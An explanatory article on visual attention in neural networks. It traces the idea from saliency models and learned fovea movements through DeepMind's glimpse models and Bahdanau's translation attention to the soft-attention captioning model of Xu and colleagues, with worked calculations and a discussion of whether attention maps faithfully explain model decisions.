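# Visual attention in neural networks: its origin, its use in image captioning and action recognition, and whether attention maps explain decisions

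## What problem was visual attention meant to solve?

Visual attention lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of an image than to others at each step of a task. (A neural network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using parameters that training adjusts on examples.) Visual attention became widely known through image captioning, in which a model writes a sentence describing a photograph. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) added attention to a captioning model and drew the weights over the photographs, so that a reader could look for a bright patch on the frisbee when the model produced the word "frisbee". They claimed that attention improved the captions and gave some insight into what the model was using, though researchers have disputed the second claim ever since.

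An image caption has to identify the objects and express how they relate, what they look like and what is going on, all in a grammatical sentence. Older systems either detected objects and put their names into templates, or found a similar captioned photograph and edited its caption to fit. By 2014 several groups had replaced both approaches with a single neural network that generated captions directly from pixels. Attention was meant to fix a weakness in that design.

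### From pixels to a feature map

The half of the design that handles the image is a convolutional network. Its layers slide filters, which are small grids of numbers, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the results, so the output is large wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network learns these patterns during training.

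Xu and colleagues used VGG, a network from Oxford that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and nearly all its filters cover 3 by 3 positions. The first layer has 64 filters, so it outputs 64 numbers at every position. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Every few layers, a pooling step halves the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window. The count of numbers per position rises from 64 to 512 through the network.

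Four pooling steps reduce the 224 positions along each side of the image to 14. The result is the feature map, a 14 by 14 grid in which each of the 196 cells holds a region vector, a list of 512 numbers. Each vector mainly describes the part of the image around its own cell, but these areas overlap a good deal. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) calculated that one value in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a slightly older network, can depend on a square 163 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide. They also found that the area with a real influence is sometimes much smaller. A bright cell on an attention map therefore does not mean that the model used only the pixels under that cell.

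VGG then pools a fifth time and passes the result through three fully connected layers, in which each output number depends on every input number. The first two layers produce 4,096 numbers each, and the third produces 1,000, one score per class. These numbers are no longer arranged in a grid, and none of them corresponds to a particular part of the picture.

The last step is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Classifiers use it to get probabilities over classes, captioning models use it for probabilities over words, and attention uses it for weights over regions.

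### One vector for the whole picture

The rest of the 2014 design came from machine translation. In an encoder-decoder, an encoder network turns the input into a vector, and a decoder network produces the output from that vector one word at a time. Training adjusts both networks together to maximize the probability of the correct translation. Captioning can use the same method, with the picture in place of the sentence to translate.

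*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues at Google, 2014) used an encoder and a decoder to caption images. The encoder was a convolutional network already trained to classify images, and its last hidden layer served as the description of the picture. The decoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a basic recurrent network, the hidden state is the only record of earlier items. An LSTM also keeps a second vector, the memory cell, and has three gates, which are sets of multipliers between 0 and 1. The gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add, and how much of the memory to release as the hidden state. Without gates, the signal that training sends back through a long sequence tends to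 shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

The caption then comes out as follows. The image vector enters the LSTM once, before any word. A marker for the start of the sentence follows, and the LSTM's output passes through a softmax that assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The chosen word becomes the next input, and so on until the model produces a stop marker. In symbols, for an image I and a caption S with words S₀, S₁ and so on, training maximises

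log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁),

the sum of the log probabilities of each correct word given the image and the words before it.

Vinyals and colleagues also tried feeding the image vector in again at every step, but the captions got worse because the network could overfit to noise in the training images. They therefore fed the image in only once, as 512 numbers, and the LSTM had to retain in its memory whatever image information later words needed. For comparison, the VGG feature map holds 196 × 512, or 100,352, numbers.

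Compressing an image into a fixed-length vector may lose details that a caption needs. The first reason to think so came from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) called the fixed-length vector a bottleneck and pointed to results in which the quality of systems using one fell quickly as sentences got longer. The analogy to images is loose, since a photograph can be more crowded but not longer.

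More direct evidence comes from reconstructing a photograph from the numbers a convolutional network computes for it. Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded AlexNet's numbers for a photograph at one layer, then gradually altered random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers, with a penalty to keep the result looking like a natural picture. From the convolutional layers they recovered something close to the original photograph, fuzzier with each layer. From the fully connected layers they recovered similar parts in a different arrangement, so a flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, at the wrong places and sizes. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports the same change at the fully connected layers in AlexNet and in networks of the VGG family.

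The loss is smaller than those pictures suggest. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to predict the photograph from AlexNet's activations. Its blurry reconstructions kept the colours and rough positions of large objects even when they started from the fully connected layers, though the average error about doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. This is compatible with the earlier pictures because many arrangements of flamingos produce nearly the same vector, but that vector still makes some arrangements likelier than others. When Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet's parameters for reconstruction, vectors of the same size gave much better images. So a good part of the loss comes from training only for the correct class label, which does little to make a network preserve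 the positions of objects.

None of these experiments involved captions, so they only make it likely that the loss harms captioning models. *From Show to Tell*, a survey by Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021), concludes that in captioning models, a single vector for the whole image compresses too much and makes specific, fine-grained descriptions hard to produce.

Xu and colleagues described the problem more cautiously, as a "potential drawback". To address it, they took the 14-by-14 feature map from an earlier layer of the network. This map keeps more detail, and each of its vectors corresponds to a part of the image, which makes it possible to select among parts. But 196 vectors are a lot to give a decoder at every word, and most of them are irrelevant to that word. Attention narrows them down. Soft attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced for translation, gives the decoder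 a weighted average of all the region vectors, with new weights for each word. Hard attention picks one region at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and gives the decoder only that region's vector.

With attention, the decoder still receives a single vector of 512 numbers at each step, but that vector can be different when it generates "frisbee" than when it generates "park".

### The datasets and the scores

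Xu and colleagues tested their models on three sets of photographs with captions written by people. Flickr8k has 8,000 images and Flickr30k has 30,000, each with five captions. MS COCO is larger and harder, with 82,783 images in its training set and pictures that show several objects in ordinary surroundings. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports that paid online workers wrote the COCO captions. They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and avoid guessing what happened before or after.

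Two scores recur in this literature. Both compare a model's caption with the human ones, the references.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the word sequences that a caption shares with reference captions. If the reference is "a dog runs on the grass" and the model produces "a dog on the grass", all five single words match, as do three of the four word pairs, one of the three triples and neither of the two four-word sequences. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of these four precisions, so this good caption scores zero. For this reason, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than for single sentences. BLEU also limits the credit for a repeated word to the number of times it appears in the reference that uses it most, and applies a brevity penalty to captions shorter than the references. In the example, the penalty would multiply the score by about 0.82. Xu and colleagues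 reported BLEU without the brevity penalty.

METEOR matches words in the model's sentence with words in the reference, counting synonyms, shared stems and paraphrases as well as exact matches. It then combines precision (the share of the model's words that were matched) with recall (the share of the reference's words that were matched), and lowers the score when the matched words are scattered in many short pieces.

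These scores are an imperfect measure of caption quality. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it against five others as if a machine had written it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human captions scored 21.7 on BLEU-4 and 25.2 on METEOR. Show and Tell, tested on its own held-out COCO images, scored higher on BLEU-4 (27.7) and slightly lower on METEOR (23.7). But when Vinyals and colleagues asked people to rate captions for Flickr8k images from 1 to 4, the model's captions averaged 2.37 and the human-written ones 3.89. They concluded that BLEU misses much of the difference that raters notice. They also found that 80% of the model's top-ranked captions already appeared in the training data, so a model can score respectably without analyzing the picture closely.

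### Plausible and faithful explanations

Neither score involves the attention weights, so judging the maps as explanations requires other terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the two that most of the later argument relies on. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

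A driver stops at a junction and tells her passenger that she stopped because the light was red. The light was red, so her answer is plausible. But if she never noticed the light and stopped because the car in front did, her answer is unfaithful. Asking more passengers whether it sounds right would not reveal this. Sending her to the same junction with the light covered would, because she would still stop when the car in front did.

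When a captioning model produces the word "frisbee", its attention map can have a bright patch on the frisbee even if the model chose the word because "a man throwing a" very often ends that way in its training captions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, defining a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the same distinction to models that combine images and text.

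Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system worked. The harm from mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one depends on the setting. It may be greatest when a judge is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it.

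They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. By that standard, an attention map could be a fair guide to one captioning model and a poor guide to another.

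## Where did neural networks that choose where to look come from?

The captioning model of Xu and colleagues combined two older ideas. The first, looking at an image one place at a time as the eye does, came from research on human and animal vision. The second, averaging over every position of the input with weights the network learns to set, came from machine translation. Researchers worked on the two separately until 2015.

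### Selection by a fixed rule

Human vision is sharpest in the fovea, a small central area of the retina. People point the fovea at one spot after another by moving their eyes several times a second in jumps called saccades.

Koch and Ullman (1985), in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, proposed how a simple network of neuron-like elements could move a focus of processing across a scene. Separate maps register colour, orientation, direction of movement and other elementary features at every location at once. A "winner-take-all" network then finds the most conspicuous location, and only that location's properties reach a central representation. Inhibiting the winner automatically moves the focus to the next most conspicuous location. Koch and Ullman also suggested that the focus should favour locations near the current one or similar to it. They designed these rules by hand, so the network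 did not have to learn where to look.

Kunihiko Fukushima's 1987 selective attention network also had a built-in selection rule, but it selected a whole pattern instead of a location. When an image contained several characters, signals running back from the recognition layers strengthened the parts of one character and suppressed the rest, so the network could recognise the characters one after another.

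In 1998 Itti, Koch and Niebur published a saliency model that computer scientists used widely. A saliency map scores each region of an image by how far its simple features, such as edges and colours, differ from its surroundings (Lindsay, 2020, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*). Image-processing systems could then concentrate on the highest-scoring regions. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) objected that such methods are mostly hardwired and usually ignore both the meaning of the scene and the task. This limits them as models of people, because viewers move their eyes differently over the same picture when asked to judge someone's age than when asked to guess their social status (Lindsay, 2020).

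### Learning to move a fovea

The obvious remedy was to have the network learn where to look. Schmidhuber and Huber (1991), in *Learning to Generate Artificial Fovea Trajectories for Target Detection*, described a system that moves an artificial fovea across a scene until it reaches a target, and that can also track a moving target. One network, the controller, learns to generate the movements without being given the correct ones. To do this, it uses a second network that learns to model how the input from the fovea changes over time.

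The second network predicts the effect of a movement. Training can then work backwards through it to find how a different movement would have changed the result, and correct the controller accordingly. cybertronai's *saccadic-target-detection*, a modern reconstruction in code, uses this method. Its controller found a blurred spot within 20 moves in all 200 test scenes, while random moves found it in 25.5% of them. The reconstruction uses simpler networks than the original and a hand-made input feature, so its results support the method but don't show how well the 1990-91 system worked.

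Rao and Ballard (1994), in *Learning Saccadic Eye Movements Using Multiscale Spatial Filters*, described each target point by the responses of filters at several orientations and sizes, and used those descriptions to learn accurate eye movements towards it. Larochelle and Hinton (2010), in *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, recognised shapes using a Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs. Their artificial retina had enough sharp pixels for only a small area of the image, so the model had to choose a sequence of positions and combine what it found at each. It combined the glimpses by multiplying a description of each one by a description of its position, because the same stroke can belong to different shapes depending on where it is. On three datasets, their model did at least as well as one trained on whole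 images.

*Learning where to Attend with Deep Architectures for Image Tracking* (Denil, Bazzani and colleagues, 2011) applied learned gaze to video. The system stores a template of the object when it first appears. In each later frame it compares one small part of the template with the corresponding part of the scene, and it keeps a set of weighted guesses about the object's position, speed and size. A comparison earns a high reward when it leaves little uncertainty about the object's location. The system learns during tracking which parts of the template earn the most reward, but its visual features are trained beforehand. Denil and colleagues contrasted this with saliency maps, because their system scores a location by how much it helps with the task, even if the location is unremarkable.

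### The Recurrent Attention Model

Mnih and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to reduce the computation needed for image recognition. The computation in a convolutional network grows in proportion to the number of pixels, many of which are irrelevant. Their Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) takes a fixed number of glimpses and then classifies the image, without ever processing the full image at high resolution.

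A *glimpse sensor* cuts several square patches out of the image, all centred on the same point. In one set-up the patches are 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and the sensor resizes them all to 12 by 12. The result is sharp in the middle and blurred further out, as in the retina. The three resized patches together hold 432 numbers, compared with 3,600 pixels in the full 60-by-60 image.

The *glimpse network* turns these numbers into 128 features, turns the coordinates of the centre into another 128, and merges the two into one vector of 256 numbers, gₜ. The *core network* is a recurrent network, and its hidden state hₜ carries what the model has gathered so far. In the classification experiments it computed

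hₜ = max(0, A hₜ₋₁ + B gₜ + b),

where A and B are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero.

Two small networks then use the hidden state. The *location network* outputs a pair of coordinates, and the model draws the centre of its next glimpse at random from a bell curve around that point. The *action network* applies a softmax over the possible classes after the last glimpse.

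Mnih and colleagues trained most of their recurrent attention model (RAM) by backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would alter the error at the output. That calculation can't pass through the steps where the model samples a location and crops the pixels there. They therefore trained the location network with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error rule that makes the sampled locations more likely when the final answer is right. The image's label is the only supervision. According to Mnih and colleagues, earlier deep-learning work, including that of Larochelle and Hinton and that of Denil and colleagues, chose each glimpse for its immediate benefit, whereas RAM's training rewards the whole sequence of glimpses.

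They tested RAM on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The original images are 28 by 28 pixels with the digit in the centre, and each glimpse was a single 8-by-8 patch, too small to hold a whole digit. With one glimpse at a random place, the model got 42.85% of the test images wrong. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% of an ordinary network that received the whole image.

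In harder versions, they put the digit at a random place in a larger image and then added fragments of other digits as clutter. The table gives the percentage of test images each model got wrong.

| Task | Convolutional network | RAM, 4 glimpses | RAM, 6 glimpses | RAM, 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at a random place, 60 × 60 pixels | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.86 | about 1.9 |
| With 4 fragments of clutter, 60 × 60 | 7.83 | 7.1 | 5.88 | 5.23 |
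| With 8 fragments of clutter, 100 × 100 | 16.51 | 14.95 | 11.58 | 10.83 |

RAM's advantage over the convolutional network was small on clean images and large on cluttered ones, as expected of a model whose glimpses can leave out clutter. But the convolutional network was a weak baseline. It had one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, which kept its number of parameters close to RAM's, so we can infer little from the table about how RAM would compare with a network as deep as VGG.

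RAM also learned a simple video game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. It received a reward only at the end, if it caught the ball. The best version caught the ball about 85% of the time, and its glimpses followed the ball near the bottom of the screen, although the training did not directly reward tracking.

### Reading several objects

RAM classified one digit per image. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014) extended it to sequences of objects. The extended model takes a few glimpses, outputs a label, takes a few more, outputs the next label, and stops when it outputs an end marker.

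The model also received a blurred copy of the entire image to help it choose a sensible location for its first glimpse. It could have classified from the blurred copy and made little use of the glimpses. To prevent this, it had two recurrent layers. Only the upper layer, which produced the locations, received the blurred copy. The labels came from the lower layer, which received only glimpses.

On images with two digits and background noise, this model had an error rate of 5%, compared with 9% for RAM. Without the blurred copy, its error rate was 7%. When it had to output the sum of two digits, its error rate was 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for a convolutional network. Its glimpses went back and forth between the digits in this task, but not when it had to name the two digits.

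Ba and colleagues then tested their approach on photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The training data gave the digits in order from left to right, but not their positions. A single model had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 3.96% for the best published convolutional network. Averaging several runs lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding a second model that read from right to left lowered it to 3.9%, about the same as the convolutional network. On larger images with more background, the pair of models outperformed a retrained convolutional network (4.46% errors against 5.60%) with about a quarter of the arithmetic (2.2 billion operations against 8.5 billion).

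Later work showed that this kind of model doesn't need random sampling. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) presents a successor trained entirely by backpropagation. The model beat the previous best result on cluttered digits and matched the best models on house numbers.

### Soft alignment in translation

Bahdanau and colleagues instead wanted a translation model that did not have to store a whole sentence in one vector. Their encoder reads the sentence with two recurrent networks, one in each direction. For each word, it joins the two hidden states into one vector that describes the word and its surroundings.

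Before the decoder produces output word i, it compares its own hidden state sᵢ₋₁ with the vector hⱼ of every input word j:

eᵢⱼ = v · tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

Here W and U are learned matrices, v is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the context vector is the weighted average

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.

The weight αᵢⱼ can be read as the probability that output word i translates input word j. The vector cᵢ is then the average vector of input words drawn with those probabilities.

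Older translation systems treated the alignment between words as a hidden variable to infer. This model calculates it directly, and every step of the calculation is smooth. For example, if three input words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first word gets a weight of about 0.665. Raising its score to 2.1 raises the weight to about 0.687, which slightly changes the context vector and the probability of the correct output word. Backpropagation can therefore work out whether a higher score would have helped, and the scoring network trains along with everything else. If the model picked a single word instead, a small change to the scores would usually leave the choice the same and occasionally switch it to a different word, so there would be no gradual effect to measure.

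The method must compute a score for every pair of input and output words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that it might limit the method for other tasks. In captioning, the model computes 196 scores per word, one for each image region, which still takes little computation compared with the convolutional network that produces the region vectors.

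They trained models on English and French text, some with sentences of up to 30 words and some with up to 50. On test sentences containing only words in the models' vocabulary, attention raised the BLEU score of the 50-word model from 26.71 to 34.16. With longer training it reached 36.15, slightly above the 35.63 of Moses, an established system that translates phrase by phrase. On all test sentences, including those with unknown words, Moses still led by 33.30 to 28.45. The gain from attention was largest for long sentences. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50.

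Bahdanau and colleagues also drew the weights as a grid, with input words along one side and output words along the other. The model translated "European Economic Area" with the French words in reverse order, and the bright cells in the grid followed the reversal. They took the grid to show which input words mattered most for each output word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares such weights with the word alignments that fast-align, a conventional tool, finds in the same sentences. It concludes that attention arguably does not function as word alignment, because the weights sometimes matched neither fast-align nor intuition.

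Xu and colleagues described their work as an extension of this translation model and both DeepMind glimpse models. Three of them had helped write those papers. Jimmy Ba co-wrote the one on house numbers, and Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the one on translation. They took the idea of selecting a single place in the image from the glimpse models. In RAM, the selected location determines which pixels the model processes next. The captioning model instead selects among region vectors that the convolutional network has already computed for the whole image, so even its hard attention saves none of that computation.

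### Who was first?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, traces these ideas to his own early work. He makes the claim in the title of a workshop keynote, *Learning gaze control, external attention, and internal attention since 1990-91* (Schmidhuber, 2022). According to his biography for the event, the "fast weight programmers" he introduced in 1991 are "formally equivalent to what's now called linear Transformers".

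Schmidhuber's case for gaze control is good. He and Huber trained a network to move a fovea without a teacher for the movements, more than twenty years before RAM. According to cybertronai, a technical report on the work appeared in April 1990, though nobody there could obtain a verifiable copy. The claim has to be limited to learned gaze, because attention in neural networks is older. Koch and Ullman's proposal dates from 1985 and Fukushima's network from 1987, and Ahmad and Omohundro (1990), in *Equilateral Triangles*, used a focus-of-attention mechanism in a network that looked for triangles among clusters of points.

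The claim about fast weights is harder to assess. A fast weight programmer is a network that changes the weights of another network while it processes a sequence. A Transformer, the design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes three vectors for each input position j: a query, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. For a query q, it scores each position by the product kⱼ · q, applies a softmax to the scores, and averages the values with the resulting weights. A linear Transformer drops the softmax, and in the simplest version the output is then

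Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q.

The left side is attention because it adds up the values with a weight for each position. On the right, the bracket is a matrix that each new input adds to, and it multiplies q as an ordinary layer's weights would. The same calculation is therefore both attention and a network that writes another network's weights. The rearrangement fails with the softmax because each weight then depends on all the scores. Without the softmax, the weights need not be positive or sum to 1. So the algebra supports Schmidhuber's claim about linear Transformers, but it does not make the 1991 method the same as the soft attention of Bahdanau and colleagues or of Xu and colleagues.

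None of the three 2014 papers cites Schmidhuber's 1990-91 work on attention. Bahdanau and colleagues named a 2013 paper by Alex Graves on generating handwriting as the nearest earlier approach. Mnih and colleagues compared their model with work by Larochelle and Hinton, Denil and colleagues, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. Ba and colleagues pointed to Itti, Koch and Niebur and to Larochelle and Hinton. All three papers cite the LSTM, and Mnih and colleagues also cite a 2007 reinforcement learning paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, so they knew some of his group's research. The two papers on glimpses should probably have cited the artificial fovea, since it addressed the same problem and also learned its movements without a teacher. The omission is less surprising in the translation paper, whose method has little in common with a moving fovea.

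### How close is this to human attention?

Psychologists use the word "attention" for several things, including general alertness, the selection of sights and sounds, and the control that lets a person switch between tasks. Lindsay describes what they have in common as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". She sees visual attention to places as the closest match with neural networks. In people, it takes two forms.

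Overt attention means moving the eyes, and RAM's sequence of glimpses, sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges, is close to this. Covert attention means favouring a place without looking at it. In a typical experiment, the participant stares at the centre of a screen while a cue marks where a faint pattern will probably appear. People do worse when the cue is wrong. Neurons that respond to the cued place typically fire 20 to 30% more. Soft attention resembles covert attention because the image stays the same while the model multiplies its response at each location by a larger or smaller number.

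The limited resource is different, though. People have only one small fovea in each eye, and RAM uses small glimpses to save computation. A captioning model with soft attention has already processed the entire image, and its limit is the space in the single vector that goes to the decoder at each step. People also tend not to return to places they have just looked at. Koch and Ullman's network had a similar built-in mechanism that inhibited each winning location, but the equations of RAM and of the translation model contain none.

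In attention experiments, a cue usually comes before the picture, whereas these networks have to use the input itself to determine where to attend. Lindsay thinks this difference may be superficial, because people outside the laboratory constantly direct their attention without a cue.

She sees a larger gap for self-attention, the Transformer's method of updating each word's vector by attending to the other words in the sentence. It has no obvious counterpart to a goal that directs the selection, and it mostly serves to produce a better description of the input. The nearest psychological parallel she offers is priming, in which reading "hospital" makes a person quicker to recognise "doctor".

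## How does soft attention produce a caption word by word?

For each word of a caption, the soft model of Xu and colleagues gives each region of the image a weight, averages the region vectors using those weights, and uses the average to update its hidden state and choose the word. *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), a survey of later transformer models, counts this model as the first deep captioning model to use attention.

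### Scoring the regions

The model treats the 14 by 14 by 512 feature map as a list of 196 region vectors, a₁ to a₁₉₆. VGG computes them once per image, and they stay the same for the whole caption. Xu and colleagues kept VGG's parameters fixed after its training on classification, so training on captions could change how the model selects among the region vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

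At step t, a small scoring network takes one region vector and the decoder's previous hidden state, and outputs a single number:

eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

The decoder's hidden state hₜ₋₁ summarizes the caption so far, so the same region can get a high score for one word and a low score for the next. A single network scores all 196 regions using the same parameters. Unlike RAM's glimpse network, it receives no coordinates, so two regions with identical vectors get the same score for any given word, wherever they are in the picture.

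Xu and colleagues describe f only as a multilayer perceptron, which is a few fully connected layers with a non-linear function between them. In the form that Bahdanau and colleagues used for translation, the score would be

eₜᵢ = v · tanh(W aᵢ + U hₜ₋₁),

with W, U and v learned as before.

Without the tanh, every word would get the same attention map. The score would be the sum of v · W aᵢ, which stays the same for the whole caption, and v · U hₜ₋₁, which is the same for every region. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax, so the second term would have no effect.

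The tanh lets the hidden state change which features of a region affect its score. Suppose the network has two hidden units and v is (1, 1). Region A contributes (1, 0) to the units and region B contributes (0, 1). If the hidden state adds (0, 3), A scores tanh 1 + tanh 3 = 1.76, and B scores tanh 0 + tanh 4 = 1.00. The second unit is on the flat part of the tanh curve, where both regions produce nearly 1, so the difference in scores comes almost entirely from the first unit. If the hidden state adds (3, 0) instead, the first unit is on the flat part and B scores higher by the same margin.

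### From scores to a context vector

A softmax turns the 196 scores into attention weights, and the context vector zₜ is the average of the region vectors with those weights:

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

This calculation can be done by hand for a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee, using four regions and only two of the 512 numbers in each region vector. The first number is large where VGG responds to fur, and the second is large where it responds to a curved plastic edge. The scores are invented.

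| Region | Vector | Score for "dog" | Weight | Score for "frisbee" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dog's head | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2. The frisbee | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 3. The dog's back | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4. Sky beside the frisbee | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.22 |

For "dog", the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The first number of the context vector is 0.61 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.69 and the second is 0.22 × 1 = 0.22, so the decoder receives (0.69, 0.22), which mostly represents fur. For "frisbee", the region vectors are the same but the scores are different, so the context vector becomes (0.17, 0.61) and the brightest cell of the map moves from the dog's head to the frisbee.

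Regions 1 and 3 have the same two numbers but different scores, so they must differ in some of the 510 numbers that the example leaves out. The averaging also discards information. The 0.69 combines fur from the head and the back, and the decoder can't recover how much came from each.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a region that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. No weight ever reaches zero, so de Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, would class this as divided attention, their term for attention that covers the whole input and suppresses no part of it completely. A region's weight also depends on how many regions there are. In the example, a region with a score of 2 got 61% of the weight. If one region out of 196 scored 2 and the rest scored 0, it would get under 4%, and it would need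 a score of about 5.7 to get 61%.

No label marks where the dog is. The training data are photographs and captions, so the scoring network can learn only from whether the correct word became more probable. If the score of region i rises slightly, the context vector changes at the rate

αₜᵢ (aᵢ − zₜ).

When the score of region i rises, the context vector moves towards that region's vector, and it moves faster if the region already has a large weight. A region with a weight near zero therefore gets almost no training signal, even if its vector would have helped.

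Training rewards a useful context vector, even if the attention weights that produce it fall on the wrong part of the image. Neighbouring region vectors describe overlapping parts of the image, so weight on a region next to the frisbee can be as useful as weight on the frisbee itself.

### The gate on the context vector

Some words need little from the picture. After "in front", the word "of" is almost certain whatever the photograph contains. But the attention weights always sum to 1, so the softmax cannot express "nowhere". Xu and colleagues therefore gave the soft model a gate, a single number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole average:

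βₜ = σ(g(hₜ₋₁))

zₜ = βₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

Here g is another small learned network, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The context vector for "dog" is (0.62, 0.20) with a gate of 0.9 but only (0.07, 0.02) with a gate of 0.1, so in the second case the LSTM has to rely mainly on the words so far. Xu and colleagues had the impression that the gate tended to be larger when the model was describing an object, as one would hope, but they gave no figures.

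The weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 for both gate values, so a map drawn from the weights alone looks the same in both cases, even though the context vector is nine times smaller in one. The gate depends only on the previous hidden state, so it can't respond to how informative the regions selected at this step are.

### From the context vector to a word

The context vector then enters the LSTM together with the previous word and the previous hidden state. The model represents each word of its vocabulary by a learned list of numbers, its embedding. If E is the matrix of embeddings and yₜ₋₁ picks out the previous word, the LSTM computes four sums of the form

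W E yₜ₋₁ + U hₜ₋₁ + Z zₜ + b,

each with its own learned W, U, Z and b. Three of the sums pass through σ and become the input gate iₜ, the forget gate fₜ and the output gate oₜ. The fourth passes through tanh and becomes the new material nₜ. The memory cell cₜ and the hidden state hₜ are then

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ nₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ),

where the multiplications go entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the memory is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new material is 0.6. The entry becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. With an output gate of 0.5, the matching entry of the hidden state is about 0.49. So most of the old memory survives, and the image can influence a word long after the step at which a region had a high weight.

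Finally, the model computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

p(yₜ) = softmax(P (E yₜ₋₁ + Q hₜ + R zₜ)),

where P, Q and R are learned matrices. The context vector appears here a second time, next to the hidden state that has already absorbed it.

Each word's score is the sum of contributions from the previous word, the hidden state and the context vector. Suppose the first two together give "frisbee" 3, "ball" 2 and "dog" 0, and the context vector adds 1, 0 and 0.5. If these were the only three words in the vocabulary, "frisbee" would have a probability of 0.86. Without the context vector's direct contribution, it would have a probability of 0.71 and would still be the most likely word. We can't tell from the formula how much of that 0.71 comes from the picture, because the hidden state mixes earlier words with the current and earlier context vectors.

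Xu and colleagues write that where the model attends next depends on the words already generated, but in their equations this dependence has a delay of one word. If a caption begins "a dog" and "dog" is replaced with "cat" before the third step, the weights for the third word do not change, because they depend on the hidden state h₂, which the LSTM computed from the first word, "a". The replacement first affects the weights for the fourth word. In normal use the delay matters less, because the model also used h₂ to choose "dog", so h₂ already contains much of the information that led to that choice.

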